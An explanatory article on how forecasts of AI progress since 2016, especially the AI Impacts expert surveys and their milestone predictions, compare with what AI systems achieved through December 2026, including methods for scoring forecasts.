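# How forecasts of AI progress since 2016 have compared with what happened

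## How forecasts of AI progress are made and scored

Forecasts of AI progress are statements about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, how well they will score on tests, or how they will affect the economy. AI researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s, and professional forecasters, company leaders and commentators now make them too. Since about 2016, forecasts have been numerous and precise enough that many can be checked against what happened.

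People draw opposite lessons from past forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, says that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had often encountered the opposite view, that people had repeatedly oversold AI and were probably doing so again. Both sides can cite real examples, so the dispute is about how to count them.

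### Milestone questions and score questions

Most checkable forecasts answer one of two kinds of question. A milestone question is about when AI will be able to do a described task. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when a machine would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A score question is about how well the best AI system will do by a set date on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a contest of this kind that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects).

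Milestones are closer than benchmark scores to what most people want to know, but people can disagree about whether a machine has reached one. Scores are much harder to dispute, although a high score may mean little outside the test, and benchmarks become less useful over time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that systems score so close to full marks that the benchmark no longer measures improvement. They add that test questions leak into training data.

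The most ambitious milestone is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace and colleagues define it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) used the same name in an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for a weaker milestone, a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. In a companion study to his history of forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) tried to define the weaker notion more precisely as a machine that matches the median worker in 95% of occupations, after six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine could meet that cost limit long before it was cheaper than a human worker.

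A person's timeline is their probability distribution over when some level of AI will arrive. Two people's timelines can differ by decades because they disagree about progress, or just because they have different levels in mind.

### Medians and intervals

A careful forecast of when an event will happen spreads probability over many dates, and forecasters usually report a few points from that distribution. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI. The 50% year is the median forecast, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after it. The range from the 10% year to the 90% year is an 80% interval, because the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the event will fall inside it.

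The median answers from their 170 respondents, who replied in 2012 and 2013, were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Half the respondents therefore put their 50% year before 2040 and half after. The mean 50% year was 2081. The form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers can raise a mean while hardly moving a median, which is why surveys tend to report medians.

Two old forecasts quoted by Muehlhauser show how much the width of an interval matters. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a central date of 1979 and a range from about 1972 to 1989. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 that the work still needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Good's range was narrow enough to be tested, and it proved wrong. McCarthy's was so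 wide that almost nothing could refute it, and it was no use for planning.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Forecasters can be given a probability and asked for the year, or given a year and asked for the probability. Consistent forecasters would imply the same probabilities either way, but survey respondents often do not. In the 2016 survey, some researchers were asked when there would be a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song, and their median answer was 10 years. Others were asked how likely this was within 10 years, and their median answer was 27.5% (Levermore, 2023).

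### Resolution

Resolution is the decision, by rules set in advance, on how a forecast question came out. Without such rules there may be nothing to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found many that nobody could judge. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" is hard to check because it didn't specify how accurate "reliable" forecasts had to be. Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, made both kinds of forecast in a 1957 talk. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess forecast was clearly wrong, since a computer first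 beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, but whether the music forecast came true depends on which critics one asks.

Forecasts can be hard to score even when the forecaster knows these pitfalls. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored the AI predictions he had published a year earlier. One referred vaguely to "impressive" progress, and he had forgotten to specify how to judge some numerical forecasts about Atari video games, so he asked outside experts to help. The 2016 survey is harder to score because respondents were told to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year, should it choose to. Laboratories do not publish what they could do if they tried, so Levermore counted only what some system had publicly done, and concedes that this probably undercounts feasible tasks.

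### The Brier score

Once a question has resolved, one can compare the stated probability with what happened. The usual measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau at a time when meteorologists had been arguing for half a century over what makes a weather forecast good. For yes-or-no events the score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

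B = (1/n) × [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²]

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take three events, with forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90%, of which the first two happen and the last does not:

| Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.81 |
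| 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The three squared gaps add up to 1.87 and average about 0.62, which is a very bad score. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Levermore notes that picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average. Brundage scored 0.22 on the 2017 forecasts and called that slightly better than chance.

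Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%. Forecasting 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and forecasting 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

Milestone forecasts must also be converted from dates to probabilities, because the formula uses probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gave a task a 10% chance of being done within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, and the forecast is scored after 5.5 years. Levermore rounded down and scored such forecasts as 10%. A smooth curve through the two points might give 25%. If the task has been done by then, the penalty is 0.81 with Levermore's method and 0.56 with the curve, so the choice of method can change the score considerably.

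A Brier score is also hard to interpret on its own, because anyone can score well on easy questions. Muehlhauser recommends comparing forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the past trend or polling educated people, but found that old forecasting exercises seldom allow this.

### Calibration, and what one surprise is worth

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and it is only part of forecasting skill. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone predict how the coin will land.

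One surprising outcome does not prove a bias. A forecaster who correctly gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each will still see at least one of them happen about 65% of the time, and critics will remember it. If forecasts are sound, about half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates, so a list of early arrivals is to be expected. Eight or more early arrivals out of ten would be stronger evidence of bias, since chance alone produces that only about one time in eighteen.

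Even that figure assumes that the ten are independent, and AI milestones rarely are. A single advance in language models can bring forward essay writing, question answering and programming together, and ten early arrivals may then amount to two or three pieces of evidence. (Early tallies have a further bias, because milestones that come ahead of time are the first to resolve.)

### Late, overconfident or out of order

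Forecasts can be wrong in several ways, which need different corrections. Suppose a forecaster gives five tasks median dates of 2022, 2024, 2026, 2028 and 2030, and each becomes possible three years before its date. The medians are too late but the order is right, so making every date three years earlier would have corrected the whole forecast.

A forecaster might predict the scores on ten benchmarks, each with an 80% interval extending three points either side of the median. If five results are eight points above their medians and five are eight points below, the medians show no overall bias, but all ten results fall outside their intervals, when about eight should have fallen inside. The intervals are too narrow, and shifting them all up or down would not fix this.

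Suppose a forecaster expects machines to clean a kitchen by 2022 and write a publishable short story by 2030, but they write the story in 2022 and clean the kitchen in 2030. The forecast dates are right on average, but the tasks are in the wrong order. Someone who looks only at the story will conclude that forecasters always underestimate progress, while someone who looks only at the kitchen will conclude that they overestimate it.

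Levermore used two tests to distinguish bad timing from bad ordering in a set of forecasts. The first was to make every waiting time one and a half times longer and score the set again, then do the same with shorter times. If either change improved the score, the forecasts had tended to be too early or too late. The second was to reassign the dates at random among the tasks. If the score got no worse, the original order held no useful information.

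### Experts and superforecasters

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, gave reasons to doubt that the people who build AI can reliably predict when it will reach a given level. Expert judgment tends to be good where experts face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but people who predict human-level AI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of 95 published timelines to a single date. These dates were commonly fifty years apart, so many of them had to be badly wrong, whenever human-level AI arrived. About a third of the expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

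Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Their findings that people tend to place AI 10 to 25 years away and that predictions vary widely mostly held up. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that published dates tend to be too early because optimists are more likely to enter the field and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

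The alternative is to ask people who are good at forecasting in general. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly political and economic. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project ran large forecasting tournaments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it does not mean a prophet. Superforecasters are rare and regularly beat the average of a crowd, but according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. Muehlhauser found that most of the project's questions were about events only one to six months ahead. Only a track record could show whether the skill extends to forecasting AI years ahead.

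### The position in 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, as Science News' *Year in review* (2016) recorded. Silver (2016) wrote that, before AlphaGo's earlier win over the European champion, people had thought such a feat "at least a decade away". Some experts had thought so, but Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous poll, and pointed to a trend extrapolation from 2011 that had missed by only a year. By contrast, Muehlhauser found that well-known forecasts from 1956 to 1973 had been far too early, though later writers often exaggerated them, and that few experts afterwards discussed HLMI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser said that people knew "very little" about when HLMI would arrive, and gave a personal 70% interval of 10 to 120 years.

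## What AI researchers predicted in surveys from 2016 on

In May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones and when it would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The dates forecast for most of the narrow milestones have now passed. The research group AI Impacts has since run the survey three more times with nearly the same questions, so the results also show how researchers' forecasts changed.

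For the first round, the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views about the future of AI might otherwise have been the most likely to reply. Respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had been cited less. This probably had little effect on the results, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. Where respondents had been undergraduates made a much larger difference. As a group, those from Asian universities expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North American universities expected it in 74.

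### From answers to a date

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so as few as 24 people judged some milestones. Some respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), while others gave a probability for each of three set dates, from 10 to 50 years ahead.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three pairs. Statisticians often use the gamma distribution for waiting times, because it begins at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. Let F(t) be the probability, according to the curve, that the event has happened within t years of the survey. The fitted curve is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

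[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the person's three waiting times, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the matching probabilities. The last step was to average everyone's curves, date by date. The group's median forecast is the date at which the average curve crosses 50%. If three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2061, the average is 50% and the group's median is 2061, although only one of the three has 2061 as their own median.

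On average, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). They gave 20 of the 32 narrow milestones, on average, at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years (by the middle of 2026).

These dates depend partly on how the answers were processed. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually cannot pass exactly through three points. It also eventually rises to 100%, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks the event may never happen. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and combining the curves involve judgement calls. When respondents named the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance, their median answer was 40 years, or 2056, five years before the aggregate date from the same survey.

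The gap can be wider for single milestones. For beating the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played, the median answer was 8.5 years, but the average curve reached 50% only after 17.6 years. For transcribing speech, the median answer was later than the average curve's, at 10 years compared with 7.8.

### The score in 2023

Levermore, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey called a task feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he compared what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He used the median answers of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years. The other respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, and the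 earliest date they were given was ten years away, so nobody could check their answers before 2026.

By his estimate, the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by that point. He judged that 10 had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21, and every change he tried made the score worse:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
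| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

(For the first row, Levermore gives 0.26 in his summary and 0.27 in the body of the article.) He concluded that the researchers had been "in general pretty accurate", and that readers who distrusted their forecasts should now trust them slightly more.

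Levermore worried about having rounded the probabilities down, but the rounding has little effect on that conclusion. If one instead joins the three published points for each milestone with straight lines and reads off the probability at five and a half years, the researchers expected 9.2 milestones and their score is 0.22.

The verdicts affect the score more, since changing one from "not yet" to "done" on a task with a rounded forecast of 10% adds 0.025. Two such tasks were close calls in February 2023: translating about as well as a fluent but untrained person, and writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks. Levermore counted neither as done, although the public had been using ChatGPT for almost three months. Reversing both verdicts would raise the researchers' score to 0.26. The version with waits 1.5 times shorter would stay at 0.29, because it gives both tasks a 50% chance,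 which adds the same amount to the score whether or not the task is done. Its disadvantage would shrink from 0.08 to 0.03. Counting only public achievements also biases the verdicts toward "not yet". The finding that researchers' forecasts were not too slow, as of early 2023, is therefore much weaker than the finding that they were not too fast.

Someone who gave every milestone the same 29% chance would have scored 0.215, while expecting the same total as the researchers, a little over 9 out of 32. The researchers' own score was 0.2125 before rounding to 0.21. They were good at guessing how many milestones would be reached, but their opinions about which ones barely improved their score.

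The shuffled dates in the last row of the table did much worse, but Levermore shuffled them only once. The average score over all possible shuffles of the rounded probabilities is about 0.27. Random distinctions between tasks worsen a score because they assign high probabilities to the wrong tasks. The researchers' distinctions were better than random, but they did not beat making no distinctions.

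The researchers' errors offset each other. Of the 20 tasks with a chance between 10% and 49%, six had happened, compared with about four implied by the straight-line reading. The six included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Of the seven tasks with a chance between 50% and 89%, only three had happened, and the other four were three game-playing tasks and folding laundry. Levermore also concluded from his verdicts that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

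### Language, code and games by December 2026

The table below updates that scoring, now nearly four years old, to December 2026 for the language, question-answering, coding and game milestones. It lists Levermore's raw medians first, then the original paper's averaged medians, both counted from mid-2016. Verdicts of "by early 2023" are Levermore's, and the others are based on what particular AI systems have publicly done. "Not shown" means there has been no clear public demonstration, which is a stricter test than the survey's.

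| Milestone | Raw median | Averaged median | Reached | Room for argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2024 | about 2023 | Quality varied between languages |
| Learn to translate speech in a new language from subtitled films | 2026 | 2026 | not shown | Current systems learn from other data too |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 2036 | 2033 | not shown | Not yet due |
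| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 2024 | about 2025, disputed | No agreed measure of how much callers mind |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 | OpenAI's Whisper came close to human accuracy, but not on every recording |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2025 | about 2024 | Short passages are easier than long ones |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | by early 2023 | Chatbots still invented some answers |
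| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | by early 2023 | The same weakness |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | by early 2023 | "Good" has no fixed standard |
| Explain its own moves in games | 2026 | 2026 | by early 2023, disputed | A clear explanation may not be the true one |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 | OpenAI's Codex worked from descriptions that differed from the survey's |
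| Learn to sort long lists of large numbers | 2021 | 2022 | by early 2023 | The exact year is unclear |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2017 to 2019 | Libratus beat professionals one on one and Pluribus at a table of six, but neither entered the tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 2021 | 2022 | 2019, disputed | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players, not clearly the very best |
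| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2025 | 2020, disputed | Agent57 beat the human baseline on the usual 57 games, and there are others |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2019 | not shown | Leading laboratories hardly tried |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | 2023 | not shown | In 2021 EfficientZero needed about two hours |
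| Beat the best Go players with a human's number of games | 2024 | 2034 | not shown | Overdue only on the raw median |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after 10 minutes | 2026 | 2028 | not shown | Overdue only on the raw median |

The averaged median forecasts had 16 of these 19 milestones being reached by the end of 2026. Nine have clearly been reached, four more have been reached on a generous reading, and three have not been demonstrated. If the forecasts were sound, somewhat more than half of the 16 should have been reached by now, because each had at least an even chance and some of the dates passed years ago. Nine would be about right, and 13 would suggest that the researchers were too cautious. Whether they were too cautious about this group of tasks therefore depends on how the four disputed milestones are counted. Levermore scored two of those, StarCraft and Atari, as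 failures.

Most of the question-answering and coding milestones came early, some at least three years before both median forecasts. The same general language models reached several of these milestones, so those results are not independent evidence.

In games, AI systems did well where the question allowed unlimited practice, as in poker, StarCraft and the full set of Atari games. Of the four game milestones that nobody has clearly reached, one limits practice to 20 minutes, one to 10 minutes, and one to as many games as a Go champion plays in a career. The researchers seem to have expected machines to learn from little experience sooner than they did. Alternatively, laboratories may have lost interest in these games once language models became more rewarding to work on. Under the survey's definition, a task counts as feasible even if nobody wants to do it, so some of these milestones may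 well have been met without anyone proving it. A current general-purpose model might beat a novice at many Atari games straight away, but its training data includes text about those games, and the Atari questions ruled out game-specific knowledge.

### Two questions with the same meaning

The answers about HLMI show the same inconsistency as those about a top-forty song. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was 40 years. When others were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. In a regression in the 2016 paper that controls for region, seniority and other differences between respondents, waits were about 30% shorter for people asked for years than for people asked for probabilities.

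The effect is only a tendency. Levermore looked at ten forecasts with a ten-year horizon and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast in five, the same forecast in three and an earlier one in two. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence about which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. That is a sensible compromise, but their published dates therefore lie between two sets of answers that disagree.

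A second difference in wording had a much larger effect. Most respondents were asked about HLMI, which is defined by tasks. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so every occupation should be automatable once HLMI exists. Yet the 2016 respondents put HLMI 45 years away and full automation 122 years away. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

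The 69-year gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts probably arose because the word "task" brings to mind things that machines already do piece by piece, while "occupation" brings to mind a whole person who is hard to replace. A difference in outlook between the two groups is an unlikely explanation, since respondents were assigned their question at random. Jobs that people will want humans to keep, or the years employers take to adopt a technology, would not justify the gap. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the HLMI question told people to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility instead of adoption. Full automation likewise requires only that machines *could* do the work. The blogger thezvi criticised the gap in *AI Impacts Survey* when the 2023 results came out.

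The answers about single occupations are no more consistent. In 2016 the groups from Europe, Asia and North America predicted that the AI researcher's job would be automated in 80, 109 and 124 years respectively, all long after the whole sample's date for HLMI. The Asian group put it five years after the automation of all occupations, which is impossible, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

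The researchers' ten-year milestone forecasts did reasonably well, and in many cases differences in wording moved them by a few years at most. But for HLMI, the choice between two nearly equivalent questions changes the answer by several decades.

### How the date for HLMI moved

Another team ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is therefore not directly comparable with the 2016 results. The 2022 round returned to the original questions and again surveyed authors from NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML.

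In 2023 the organisers widened the pool to six conferences and journals, wrote to about 20,000 authors and paid many of them $50 to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15% and argues that this is normal for such a large mailing. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. They most often skipped the question about when the job of AI researcher would become automatable. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

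The three comparable rounds with published dates gave these medians:

| Round | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in 2026. The summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts moved earlier again, but it does not give a year for HLMI. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054.

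Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 38 years to 24. A large revision can be reasonable after important news, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in those months. But forecasters should also have allowed for such news beforehand. Someone who in 2022 had thought it quite likely that a general-purpose chatbot would soon pass professional exams would have had little reason to bring their forecast date forward by 13 years when one did. The size of the revision suggests that many respondents had thought that kind of progress unlikely or had not considered it.

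The lack of movement in the HLMI date before 2022 supports the second possibility. Between 2016 and 2022, language models went from producing a few coherent sentences to writing passable articles and working code, and the HLMI date moved by one year. Over the same period, the date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later, and it then moved 48 years earlier in the next 14 months. The small change in the HLMI date could mean that progress had matched expectations, but it is hard to think of events that would justify both changes in the occupation date. They look more like the result of people answering a difficult question quickly. In the 2016 survey, a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive.

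Part of the 2023 shift may also come from the wider pool of respondents, since four of the six venues were new that year. The 44-year gap between the Asian and North American groups in 2016 shows how much the mix of respondents can matter. The effect of the wider pool is hard to separate from the effect of the news because both changes happened at the same time.

Respondents were therefore not firmly committed to the early HLMI dates, and 2061 deserved much less confidence than the survey's careful method might suggest. The 2047 date calls for the same caution. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. What has happened since the surveys doesn't settle much yet either. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive, but that is the outcome a sound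 10% forecast would have nine times out of ten.

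## Forecasts about generated text, images, music and video

Six of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey were creative tasks, and Grace and colleagues' averaged medians for them range from 9 to 33 years. The forecast periods in the table start in mid-2016. The table also lists Levermore's February 2023 verdicts alongside what AI systems had publicly done by December 2026.

| Milestone | Averaged median | Date | Verdict in February 2023 | Reached |
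|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 9 years | 2025 | No | about 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 9.6 years | 2026 | No | 2023 |
| Produce a song indistinguishable from a named artist's | 10.8 years | 2027 | No | not shown |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 years | 2027 | No | disputed |
| Make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 11.6 years | 2028 | Yes | between 2020 and 2023 |
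| Write a New York Times best-seller | 33 years | 2049 | No | not shown |

AI clearly reached three of the six milestones, all before their averaged forecast dates, and the dates for the other three have not yet passed. The researchers look less cautious by the raw medians, which put the essay in 2023, the year AI achieved it, and both songs in mid-2026.

### Essays, voices and video

The essay had to earn high grades in a history class and "pass plagiarism detectors". A month after Levermore's negative verdict, OpenAI released GPT-4, which earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for American high-school students that includes essays. The condition about plagiarism was easy to meet, because the detectors of 2016 looked for copied passages and a language model writes new ones. Many schools now use software that tries to recognise AI writing. If the condition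 had covered that kind of detector, the verdict would depend on the software.

The standard for reading aloud was a recording that an expert listener could not distinguish from a voice actor's. Synthetic voices met this standard for short passages in about 2024, a year before the averaged median forecast, but the question did not specify a passage length.

Levermore's list shortens the video milestone to "Generate video from a photograph", which is misleading because the full question in Grace and colleagues starts from a short video. The system must use that video to build a 3D model of the scene good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle, such as a walk through a house along another path. In 2020 researchers introduced neural radiance fields, a method that trains a small network on pictures of one scene and renders the scene from new positions. The method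 could not show parts of the scene missing from the pictures, so a strict judge might pick a later year, but is unlikely to pick one as late as 2028.

### Songs, charts and best-sellers

To meet the survey's criterion, a system had to produce a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" as a complete audio file. The closest known attempt is "Rubberz", released under the name of the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. It had reached No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, according to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026). The rapper and his producer denied that AI had made it. Another producer then showed how easily the music generator Treblo could reproduce its vocal style, and Treblo's detection tool rated the track "Very likely Treblo".

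A chart position of No. 58 does not meet the forecast, if the forecast is read literally. The position is also poor evidence of the song's quality, since Stereogum's reviewer called the song "genuinely terrible" and an established rapper released it to an existing audience. Listeners, marketing and a public argument about the song's origin can all affect a chart position.

Songs made with AI have topped other charts. In late 2025 "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song by a band called Breaking Rust, led Billboard's list of best-selling country downloads, as heise online's *Walk My Walk* reported. That chart is much narrower than the Hot 100. In November 2026 "The Adult I Dreamed Of" went to No. 1 on Melon, South Korea's largest music streaming platform, and stayed there for more than a week. According to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), two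 professional producers made it using the generator Suno for the vocals, while people wrote the lyrics and planned and edited the song. It had been out since June and became popular as background music for short videos.

The biggest hit was outside the United States and had substantial human help, and the US hit that seems to have come mainly from prompts did not reach the Top 40. Forecasters have also had difficulty deciding what counts as an AI song. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a forecasting contest, put the chance of an AI song reaching the top 20 before 2027 at between 5% and 80%, depending on the definition.

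The rules of the charts are changing as well. In July 2026 the three major record companies and several independents proposed that charts should admit AI-assisted tracks but exclude entirely AI-generated ones, according to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules for when AI-generated tracks can* (2026). Australia's recording industry adopted a ban on wholly generated tracks the following month, as reported by McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*. If the US chart did the same, no purely generated song could ever meet the literal milestone, however good it was. The survey asked only what was feasible, and on that reading AI has probably passed the test already, about a year before the averaged median. (It has had many attempts. The streaming service Deezer estimates that 44% of the tracks uploaded to it are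 AI-generated, Stereogum reports, so a hit is the best of an enormous number.)

The survey's example of imitating a named artist was a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. No well-known listening test has shown that a system can match a singer's melodies, words and voice at once without human help, and companies have legal reasons not to offer this. In 2023 an anonymous producer's "Heart on My Sleeve" convincingly copied the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, but a person had written the song. A Korean critic told The Korea Times that the public can no longer distinguish AI music from music made by people, which is a lower standard than imitating a particular singer.

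The best-seller forecast has another 23 years to run. No novel known to be AI's work has made the New York Times list, though an author who used AI heavily might not admit it. As with songs, sales depend on more than the writing. Audiences already buy and watch AI-made stories in cheaper formats. In May 2026, 89 of the 100 most popular animated dramas on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were AI productions, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Marginal Revolution. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions for the year, mentions story games on the Steam store that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI's work, but says most probably needed much more human guidance than one paragraph of instructions.

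### The bet on composed images

Public bets can avoid some of these arguments by fixing the test and the judge in advance. The best-known bet on generated images fixed both, but people still disagreed for years about who had won.

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was new. It could draw every object in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expected such faults to go away within "a few months". A commenter called Vitor replied that the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms they agreed:

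- On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would get five prompts and ten attempts at each.
- Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right "in every particular".
- If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

The other four prompts described a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Each also specified a style, such as stained glass or pixel art.

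| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

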